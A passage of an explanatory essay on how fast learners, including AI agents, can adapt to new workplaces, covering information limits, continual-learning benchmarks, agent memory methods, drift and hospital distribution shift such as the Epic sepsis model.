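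A learner that reasons better still needs as many pass/fail results, but it can find a more informative measurement. Suppose a unit fails when it is too long, lengths follow a bell curve of known width, and the plants differ only in their average length. A change in yield from 90% to 92% then means the average has shifted by 0.124 standard deviations. Measuring length gives 0.0076 of evidence per unit, about three times as much as recording a pass or fail, so the number of units needed drops from 1,260 to about 390. If the shift comes from a setting on one machine, an engineer who suspects this could settle the question by reading a dial.

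### Sites that look the same

If observations provide no evidence about a quantity, no number of them is enough to learn it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different patterns of observations. If two sites agree on everything a learner can observe, the learner can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

Suppose a warehouse's records show that sacks of flour weigh 10.2 kilograms on arrival. Either the supplier overfills its 10-kilogram sacks by 2%, or the warehouse's scale reads 2% too high. Both explanations predict the same records, so even ten years of them wouldn't change the odds the learner started with. Unlike a learner whose prior for the truth is zero, this one already gives the right explanation some probability. Someone could find out which explanation is right in a minute by putting a known weight on the scale.

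The learner may not need to know which explanation is true. If its job is to predict the next reading, 10.2 is the right answer under both. It needs to know only if it has to act on the difference, for example by complaining to the supplier. The ambiguity is more dangerous when two chemical plants have identical logs but the emergency relief valve at one of them has seized. The difference won't show until someone tests the valve or an emergency requires it to open.

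A learner that chooses its own measurements faces the same limit. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, starts from a standard identity for comparing two possible situations:

total evidence = sum over all measurements of (expected number of uses × relative entropy per use)

This holds even if the learner chooses each measurement based on earlier results. Those choices depend only on past observations, so they add no evidence about which site it is at. If every available measurement has a relative entropy of zero, the total is also zero. In the flour example, the daily records contribute nothing, however many there are, while the known weight contributes a lot immediately.

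### What choosing observations well can save

By the same identity, a learner should use the measurement with the highest relative entropy to tell two sites apart quickly. Choosing measurements well can save much more when there are many possibilities. If one of 1,024 sections of pipe is blocked, checking them one by one takes about 512 inspections on average. Testing the pressure at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half with the blockage, and so on, takes ten tests.

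Researchers can similarly learn cause and effect from fewer experiments by setting many variables at once. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) ask how many experiments it takes to work out which of *N* variables affect which others. An experiment here means setting some of the variables at random and observing the rest. If each experiment sets only one variable, it takes *N* − 1 experiments, or 1,023 for 1,024 variables. If each can set any number of variables, it takes log₂ *N* + 1, or 11.

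Eleven experiments can be enough if each variable is given a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised one directly affects the other. The eleventh experiment changes nothing and shows which pairs are directly connected. Together, the 11 experiments determine the direction of every connection.

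Eberhardt and his co-authors prove that 11 experiments is also the minimum in the worst case. If each experiment can randomise at most eight variables, the number rises to 319. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and exact results from each experiment, which in practice could take thousands of trials. The operators of a working plant are also unlikely to let anyone randomise 512 of its settings at once.

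Scarlett and Cevher show that the total information a learner gets is at most the sum of what the separate observations supply, even if it chooses each one based on the results so far. Ten yes-or-no answers therefore never yield more than ten bits, however well the learner chooses its questions. Choosing well removes waste, so it saves the most observations where the obvious procedure is very wasteful, as with the pipe. It saves none when the learner can only repeat the same measurement.

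### Physics from a falling apple

The best-known claim about how little data a very capable learner would need comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, sending one bit per second to a human civilisation full of Einsteins. The first picture, of about 4.2 million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next comes ten years later. After two pictures, researchers have worked out that they show objects moving in five-dimensional space. One group derives equations of motion from the first 32 rows of the second picture and correctly predicts much of the other 224. The third picture forces a major revision, but the later ones contain few surprises.

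In this story, humanity represents the AI and the slow-witted senders represent its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that a bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that nothing can be learned about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. But he objects that people who hear of a limit assume it must be close to what humans achieve.

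In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal conceded that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. It might learn from two frames that objects exist in three dimensions, and from three that they can accelerate. But returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing about the fall beyond what the first 2,000 showed.

The reply also argues that the frames don't point to Newton's theory of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against a force between masses. Many other theories fit equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, for instance, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose there is an object out of frame some 25 orders of magnitude more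 massive than anything in view.

The attraction between the apples is also far too weak for a webcam to detect. According to titotal, it is about two trillionths of a newton for two small apples half a metre apart, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. If the force of the wind varied randomly by about 0.02 newtons from one drop to the next, then by the yield calculation, 20-to-1 evidence of the attraction would take about 6 × 10²⁰ drops. Even that many might not be enough because, as titotal points out, the apples could change the airflow in a way that draws them together. Gravity and airflow would then produce the same videos. Henry Cavendish could measure the force in the eighteenth century only by using very heavy balls and shielding his apparatus from air currents.

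Yudkowsky's defenders reply that titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one in the story, because considering a hypothesis is not the same as thinking it probable. They also argue that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory for a mind fluent in the mathematics, so it would not need special evidence to be a candidate. And they say a real photograph records more than a fall, including shadows, refraction, and evidence that apples grow and someone builds cameras. But titotal's two example pictures were computer graphics made by software with no general relativity in it, so an AI that inferred Einstein's theory from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

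In comments on the story *That Alien Message*, one reader objected that its human scientists can decode the signal only because they grew up with a wealth of other experience. Another doubted that an AI could infer human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species might have made the same video. A third replied that the physics might at least make some kinds of mind more likely than others, but agreed that the AI would need more direct data.

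Yudkowsky is right that the number of bits is not the obstacle. An ordinary webcam frame holds about seven million bits, and the equations of a physical theory might take a few thousand to write down. The limit on what a learner could infer is therefore far above what people usually manage. His literal claim about general relativity may be true, but it is weak, because a learner can consider a hypothesis without any evidence for it. The frames can't show that general relativity is better than Newton's theory, because the two predict practically identical videos of a falling apple.

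The strongest arguments titotal makes are that rival theories can fit the same observations and that some effects are too small to detect in them. More intelligence would not overcome either problem without a different observation. The argument from diminishing returns is narrower because it applies to more frames of the same fall, not to a new kind of measurement. Titotal also says that a real AI would be much less restricted than one that sees only a few frames.

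Unlike either writer's AI, an agent at a workplace can arrive already knowing physics. It may have very little left to learn, such as which of forty suppliers a clinic stopped using after a bad delivery. That is 5.3 bits of information, which the agent may be able to get by asking the practice manager.

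## Written site knowledge: reading it, holding it and keeping it current

If the clinic keeps a list of its suppliers in a shared folder, the agent can read it instead of asking the practice manager. The case for quick adaptation is strongest at sites like this, where people have already written down most of what a newcomer needs. Software is the best example. A codebase, the collection of files that make up a program, contains the exact instructions the program follows. It usually also includes tests, a history of changes, and comments that explain some of the code.

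### Learning a codebase by reading it

In their February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves. He concluded that a lack of on-the-job learning was not what held coding agents back.

Patel replied that code is a special case because the codebase acts as an external memory. He thought this was why AI had advanced so quickly at coding, and he didn't know how many other jobs had such a memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view. He argued that if reading the codebase into the context gives the model everything a person would have to learn on the job, then the model has done in one session what takes a new engineer six months.

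Both men accept that a model can learn a well-recorded site by reading. They disagree about how many sites are well recorded, and no example from software can settle that. Even a codebase shows what the program does, but often not why the engineers rejected a simpler design or which customer relies on an odd behaviour.

Patel then raised a study that seemed to contradict Amodei's account. As he remembered it, developers felt more productive with AI but got 20% less work merged into their projects. The study, a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured time rather than merged work. According to the blog of Willison, a software developer, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

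This fits Patel's argument, since the developers knew their repositories well and the AI tools of early 2025 lacked that knowledge. But the trial compared developers working with and without AI, so the extra time could also have gone into writing instructions, waiting for output or checking it. To measure how much the missing knowledge slowed the work, METR would have had to compare the same tool with and without experience of the repository.

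The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

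METR's other estimates are higher and less reliable. In February 2026, METR had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Amodei's estimate of the overall speed-up from coding models was only 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

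These figures make it likely that AI now saves developers time, but they don't show how well it learns a particular codebase. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named *CL-bench*, tested that more directly. In one of its six tasks, an agent fixes 19 issues in the same codebase and scores higher the fewer steps it takes. Asawa and colleagues ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every issue. On this task, even the system that learned most across the whole benchmark did about equally well both ways.

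The agent may have failed to learn from the earlier issues. But Amodei would also expect this result if a fresh copy can find whatever it needs in the code each time, because experience would then add little. Asawa and colleagues chose tasks with room for improvement, so the first explanation is more likely, but the overlap between the two sets of scores doesn't prove it.

Their results cover only models from spring 2026 and earlier. For newer models, the closest evidence is SlopCode Bench, which tests coding agents on software whose requirements keep changing. On the leaderboards published alongside Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.1% on SlopCode Bench, the newer GPT-6 Astra scores 31.6%, and Opus 5.5 scores 29.6%.

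### How much experience fits in a context window

If a site has nothing like a codebase, the agent could keep a record of its own work and read that instead. Estimates of how much experience would fit in a context window differ enormously.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, so a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer work. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasts, assumes 30,000 tokens a day, mostly text. At that rate, 15 million tokens cover 500 days, which he considers more than enough to go from starting a job to knowing it well. At Epoch AI's rate, 15 million tokens would cover one working day.

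| What the record contains | Tokens per eight-hour day | Working time in 1 million tokens | Working time in 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screenshots a second | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | about 1 day |
| All text read, plus thoughts in words | about 100,000 | 10 days | 150 days |
| Selected text | 30,000 | 33 days | 500 days |
| Short notes on ten tasks | 10,000 | 100 days | 1,500 days |

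The screenshot record is 480 times as long as Nesov's, mostly because two images taken half a second apart are usually almost identical, while a text log can leave out whatever hasn't changed. Epoch AI's own estimate for text is much closer to Nesov's. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, and rounds the total to 100,000, or about 35 million a year.

Whether text is enough depends on how the sites differ. A text log can record who approves unusual orders, but it would probably miss much of what a video editor learns about timing or a technician learns about how a good slide looks. The agent could keep a few well-chosen images for those.

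In January 2026, Transformer put the longest context windows at one to two million tokens. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold two million, so the largest windows on sale had hardly grown. Epoch AI had earlier estimated much faster growth of thirtyfold per year, which would take a window from one million tokens to 15 million in about ten months.

Memory is one reason. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculated for Llama 3, a context of 15 million tokens would occupy 4.8 terabytes. By Nesov's count, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one agent's 500 days would fill about a third of it. Models that store less per token would need less memory. But according to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

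Because models lose accuracy in long contexts, a large window is also less useful than its size suggests. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Some models went badly off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full.

Keeping the full history in context is affordable for dozens of related tasks, but probably not for years of work. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through 301 problems this way for about $30, or ten cents a problem.

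### Context, notes and weights

The simplest way to keep site knowledge is to leave the whole record in the model's context. The model stores some intermediate results for every token it has read and uses them each time it produces a new token. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the record eventually fills the context window.

Notes avoid this limit. At the end of a task, the agent writes down what a fresh copy of itself would need to know. The harness, the software that runs the agent, saves these notes and puts the most important ones into the context at the start of the next task. Longer documents stay on disk, where the agent can search them. Some systems automate this. One, Mem0, extracts facts as the agent works. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, it retrieved the ten facts that seemed most relevant at each step. A note is useful only if the agent realised that the fact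 would matter later and can find it when it does.

The last option is to train the lessons into the weights. This frees the context but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older knowledge. Transformer describes two common workarounds. Developers can mix old data with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each site could have its own set of added weights, which would take up about as much storage as a short phone video. LoRA works well for small updates but can't teach a model a very different skill.

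Researchers are also trying to make weight changes faster. Sakana AI has trained a second network that produces a LoRA update directly from a document, without the usual training run. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Google's HOPE model has some layers that change quickly to adapt and others that change slowly to preserve older knowledge. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests done before release may no longer apply to a model that keeps learning afterwards.

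Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of using context and notes, though they did not test weight changes. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each system achieved through experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

For example, if a fresh copy scores 40 out of 100 and an experienced one scores 55, the gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

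| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% |

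Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the notepads and of ACE, which was the most expensive system at about $63 a run. It is less clear for the others, because Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code's difference from it was within the margin of error. The comparison also favours full histories because the sequences had at most 120 problems, whereas an agent that has worked somewhere for two years will need notes of some kind.

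Those notes need good organisation. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which the same families of problems recurred, and they saved instructions that had passed a test. When each agent retrieved only instructions from the same family of problems, its average score was 0.063 higher than when it used one shared memory for everything, and 0.055 higher than when it never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than a memory that was never updated. A hospital agent might have the same problem if it applied the pharmacy's rules in the kitchen.

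### Whether notes can replace learning in the weights

The post *Prosaic Continual Learning*, subtitled *When Memories Get Good*, argues that notes are enough. It describes a hypothetical model with a million-token context window that reserves half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, the other half lasts 50 days. The developer then releases a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day in total, the space would last 500 days, and most notes could point to longer documents on disk.

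According to the post, people need to store experience in long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once. A model can hold several books' worth in its context, so it has less need to change its weights. The post argues that existing notes are poor because they are hard to write, since the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't. Developers could train this skill directly by having one copy of a model write notes for another. They would reward the first copy according to how well the second does on both similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach models to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal is plausible, but the post reports no experiment.

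Byrnes argues that notes and long contexts help a system keep track of information but not build new ways of understanding the world, which he thinks is the harder part of continual learning. His example of real continual learning is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that started with random weights and reached expert level by changing them over many games against itself. He argues that no system of notes could let a fifteen-year-old do the work of someone who has spent twenty years becoming a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

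He also imagines sealing a data centre full of AIs for the equivalent of a hundred years. He thinks a population of human geniuses would come out with entirely new sciences, but he doubts that language models with fixed weights would, because he thinks a model could not understand, criticise and build on a radically new field from a textbook in its context. When a reader asked about this in terms of Bayesian inference, he answered that the true hypothesis would lie far outside the range a model can consider, however long its context, so its prior would be zero, in the terms of the invoice example.

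If Byrnes is right, fixed weights would limit what AI could discover over decades, but they would matter much less for learning a new site. He accepts that language models can imitate someone who has just spent a month on an introductory course in an established branch of mathematics. Someone's first month at a new dental practice should be easier to imitate, because it consists mostly of learning facts and habits that make sense to any dentist. His objection would apply at a site where people have developed ideas that exist nowhere else, such as a laboratory that has spent ten years on its own unpublished theory. He offers no measurement for that case. GPT-5.1's low score on *CL-bench* is some evidence for his view, but the model is old and the benchmark covers many kinds of tasks.

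### What the Continual Learning Exam measures

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu et al., 2026) tests whether agents get better at realistic professional work as they gain experience. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the chip's security and write a notice for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes from one level or task to the next.

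Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. In one run, agents could submit their work once per level. In a second run, agents that failed a level could try once more after feedback on which broad category of requirements they had missed. The feedback and extra attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, improved from 42.2% to 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Its second run cost $721, or about $6 a task. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%. One combination got slightly worse.

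The scoring would produce low pass rates even if the agents learned well, so the best agents' pass rates of below half don't show that they fail to learn more than half the time. To pass a level, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 18.7 items at the first level and 36.8 at the fifth. Suppose an agent gets each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others. With no change in skill, it would pass a typical first level 57% of the time (0.97^18.7) and a typical fifth level 33% of the time (0.97^36.8).

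Levels that an agent never reaches also count as failures. If all five levels were open from the start, an agent with a 70% chance of passing any level it attempts would score 70% on average. Because each level unlocks only after the agent passes the previous one, it would pass an average of 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ = 1.94 levels and score 39%.

Grading adds some noise. The AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. Each level has about 27 items, so if the grader's errors were independent, it would disagree with the humans on at least one item in more than half of submissions. Many of those disagreements would not change the result, but a single one could cause a perfect submission to fail.

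The 5.3-point improvement doesn't measure learning across tasks either, because it combines the effect of the feedback with that of a second attempt. Zhao and colleagues say that isolating the benefit of retained knowledge would require comparing these agents with ones that start each task without their notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends the same comparison as a general rule. It also notes that such a reset is harder when the lessons are stored in the model's weights than when they are in a database that can be deleted.

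The results also don't show that agents learned well as they progressed. When an agent passed the first level of a task, it went on to pass the second in a median of 55% of tasks. The figure rose to 80% from the fourth level to the fifth. But an agent reaches the fifth level only in tasks it is already good at, so the rate might have risen without any learning.

The clearest comparison in the exam is between two harnesses running the same six models. In the second run, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. That gap is twice the median benefit of feedback and another attempt. Better memory may explain some of it, and better use of tools the rest.

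The exam's published results include no models newer than Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and their contemporaries, apart from one comparison of three successive Gemini Flash models. In that comparison, the newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 30.7% of levels, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%. Stronger models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better, so 47.7% is not a good guide to what the best agents of December 2026 can do.

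### When the site changes

Knowledge of a site can also go out of date as staff leave, suppliers change their packaging and managers replace software. These changes, called drift, can make a once-correct note harmful.

*Continual Learning Bench* includes a test of drift. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where many names are cryptic and the conventions are inconsistent, with electronics priced in cents and other products in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

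The study also measured separately how much each system carried over when conditions changed and how well it adapted afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well. Claude Code and the systems with full histories adapted more quickly. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, so most of its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Notes seem to preserve old lessons better, including those the agent should drop.

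An agent can also be too quick to drop a belief. In another task from the same benchmark, the agent maps radio transmitters from 90 successive scans. Some transmitters stay silent for long periods and then start again. An agent that deletes each transmitter when it goes quiet will lose correct information, so it should keep the transmitter on the map and mark it as inactive.

An agent can use Bayes' rule to judge whether the site has changed or it has just had bad luck. Suppose a note names the person who approves unusual orders. While the note is correct, following it works 95% of the time and fails only when that person is away. If someone else has taken over, following the note works half the time, because colleagues sometimes forward the request. Each failure is therefore ten times as likely if the note is out of date (50% against 5%). If the agent starts by assuming a 1% chance that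 the note is out of date, two failures in a row raise that chance to about 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. Each success roughly halves the odds that the note is out of date.

To notice that a site has changed, the agent has to record what it expected to happen and compare that with the result. Saving the date and source of each note also helps the agent decide which facts to check first, starting with those most likely to have changed, such as a staff rota. One observation is enough to detect some changes, such as when a query returns an error because a table no longer exists. Changes that produce no error are more dangerous. If a price column switches from cents to dollars, for example, queries will still run but the totals will be wrong.

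For recorded facts, the agent can often avoid the problem by saving where the information is instead of copying it. It can then read the current list of suppliers each time it places an order. This works especially well for code, because the computer runs the same files that the agent reads. But the staff of a plant can stop following a manual without anyone updating it. If they stopped following page 12 three years ago, an agent that rereads the page every morning will still be wrong until it compares the page with what they actually do.

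## When the same measurement means something else: hospitals and laboratories

Accurate, up-to-date hospital records can still mislead a newcomer, because the same entry can mean different things at different hospitals. A raised blood marker may usually indicate infection at one hospital and recent surgery at another. An agent that learned the marker's meaning at the first could read the number correctly at the second and still draw the wrong conclusion about the patient.

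Most of the evidence comes from narrow predictive models, because hospitals have used them for years and researchers have measured what happens when a model is moved to a new site. A general agent would face the same differences between sites, though it might have more ways to discover them.

### Different inputs or different meanings

Let *X* be a model's input, such as an image of a slide or a set of test results, and *Y* what the model has to predict, such as whether the patient has cancer. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given input. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues call a change in P(X) an X-shift and a change in P(Y|X) a Y|X-shift.

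A new stain or scanner mainly causes an X-shift. The images may look pinker, but the same cells are still cancerous. A Y|X-shift occurs when the same input predicts a different outcome because the patients, their treatment or the record-keeping differ.

Suppose a model has learned at Hospital A to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a single blood marker. It then moves to Hospital B, which could differ in either way:

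| | Patients with a raised marker | Sepsis if raised | Sepsis if normal | Sepsis overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Hospital B, if only the inputs differ | 50% | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Hospital B, if only the meaning differs | 20% | 10% | 7% | 7.6% |

If only the inputs differ, Hospital B has sicker patients than Hospital A, but a raised marker means the same thing at both, so the model's prediction for each patient is still right. The meaning would differ if, for example, many of Hospital B's patients had just had surgery, which raises the marker without infection, and others took drugs that suppress it. The model would then estimate three times the true risk for patients with a raised marker and less than half the true risk for everyone else.

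Unlabelled data (local records without outcomes) can help with an X-shift. A few hundred unlabelled slides show what colours a laboratory's stain produces, and software can adjust those colours to resemble the ones in the training images. Another method gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble local ones. Both methods assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

Unlabelled data can't reveal the change of meaning in the table. At each hospital, one patient in five has a raised marker, so the test results alone provide no evidence of a difference. Even the overall sepsis rate is the same. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives a general version of this, in which two measurements swap their effects on the outcome while the distributions of inputs and outcomes stay unchanged.

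To discover such a change, the learner needs data on which of Hospital B's patients developed sepsis, or information about what caused the change. If it learns that recent surgery raises the marker, it can add surgery to its inputs. The marker and surgery together may then predict sepsis equally well at both hospitals. Without that input, no single rule can be right at both, because identical test results require different predictions at each hospital.

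Real sites often differ in both population and measurement conventions. One test case in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) moves a model to a hospital where both differ.

### What happened when models moved

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from those places and from hospitals in Indiana. They used 158,323 images in all. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

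| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from the other source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Most of the large apparent improvement from training on both sources disappeared when Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each source separately. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one source.

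The combined model could get its high score by recognising the hospital. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A separate network correctly identified the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any medical information, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When the rate was ten times higher at one, the model did better on images from those hospitals and worse in Indiana. A medically irrelevant difference between images can therefore do harm if a model has learned to use it as a shortcut.

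Some of the differences between hospitals may also have come from the labels. At the NIH and Mount Sinai, software extracted the diagnoses from written reports, using a different method at each, while people labelled the Indiana images.

Labels were a bigger problem for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

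According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is a different *Y* from when patients have it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Part of the fall in AUC therefore came from the change of definition, and would have appeared even if the model had stayed at its original sites.

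*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of this first version produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### How often the meaning changes

Liu and colleagues measured whether models for tabular data lose more performance when the relationship between input and outcome changes or when the mix of cases changes. They compared each model's performance at the old and new places on the kinds of case that are common at both. If a model does worse on these cases at the new place, the relationship must have changed. They attribute the rest of the loss to the different mix of cases.

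In 169 pairs of places or periods, models lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy after the move. In 87% of these pairs, Y|X-shift caused more than half of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) extended the work to eight datasets and 45 methods. Y|X-shifts were still the most common kind, and algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

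The original five datasets cover income, health insurance, house moves, taxi rides and road accidents, so the 87% is not an estimate for hospitals. But the likely reason for the figure also applies to hospitals. Liu and colleagues suspect that tables leave out facts that affect the outcome, such as the local economy. They expect fewer Y|X-shifts in images, which usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. By this reasoning, a sepsis model that uses test results should be harder to move to a new hospital than a model that classifies cells on a slide.

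They also show how to reduce a Y|X-shift by addressing its cause. A model trained on 20,000 Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Using labelled data from Puerto Rico, the researchers found that the two places differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added each person's English proficiency from the census, which cut the loss to 2.1 points. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota, so which missing information helps depends on the site.

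A general agent might think of language before seeing any local incomes, because it knows that most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. This could be a large advantage over the models in these studies, which can use only the facts in their table. But the agent would still need data to find out how much language matters.

Even when nobody knows the cause, the learner can still choose its local cases well. Liu and colleagues found that 250 cases from the group with the largest discrepancy improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than 250 randomly chosen cases did.

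### Hospitals that train on their own patients

Epic's second sepsis model, which is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026), shows what is possible with plenty of local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on.

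The new model beat the old one at all four systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. But Wong and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from local training, because no site ran the new model without local training and Epic had also changed the algorithm.

Even after local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital decides how high a score triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. To set even this one number well, a hospital needs to know which of its own patients developed sepsis.

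Some of the remaining differences reflect how hard the task is at each site. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where more patients developed sepsis late in their stay. Sepsis that begins in hospital tends to be more complex and harder to predict, so more local data might not close this gap.

Other differences came from how staff work. Epic's model needs a blood count before it can score a patient reliably in the first hour. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 10% at Emory, because the patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. A better model might work without the blood count, or the hospital could run the test sooner.

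### Making new stains and scanners harmless

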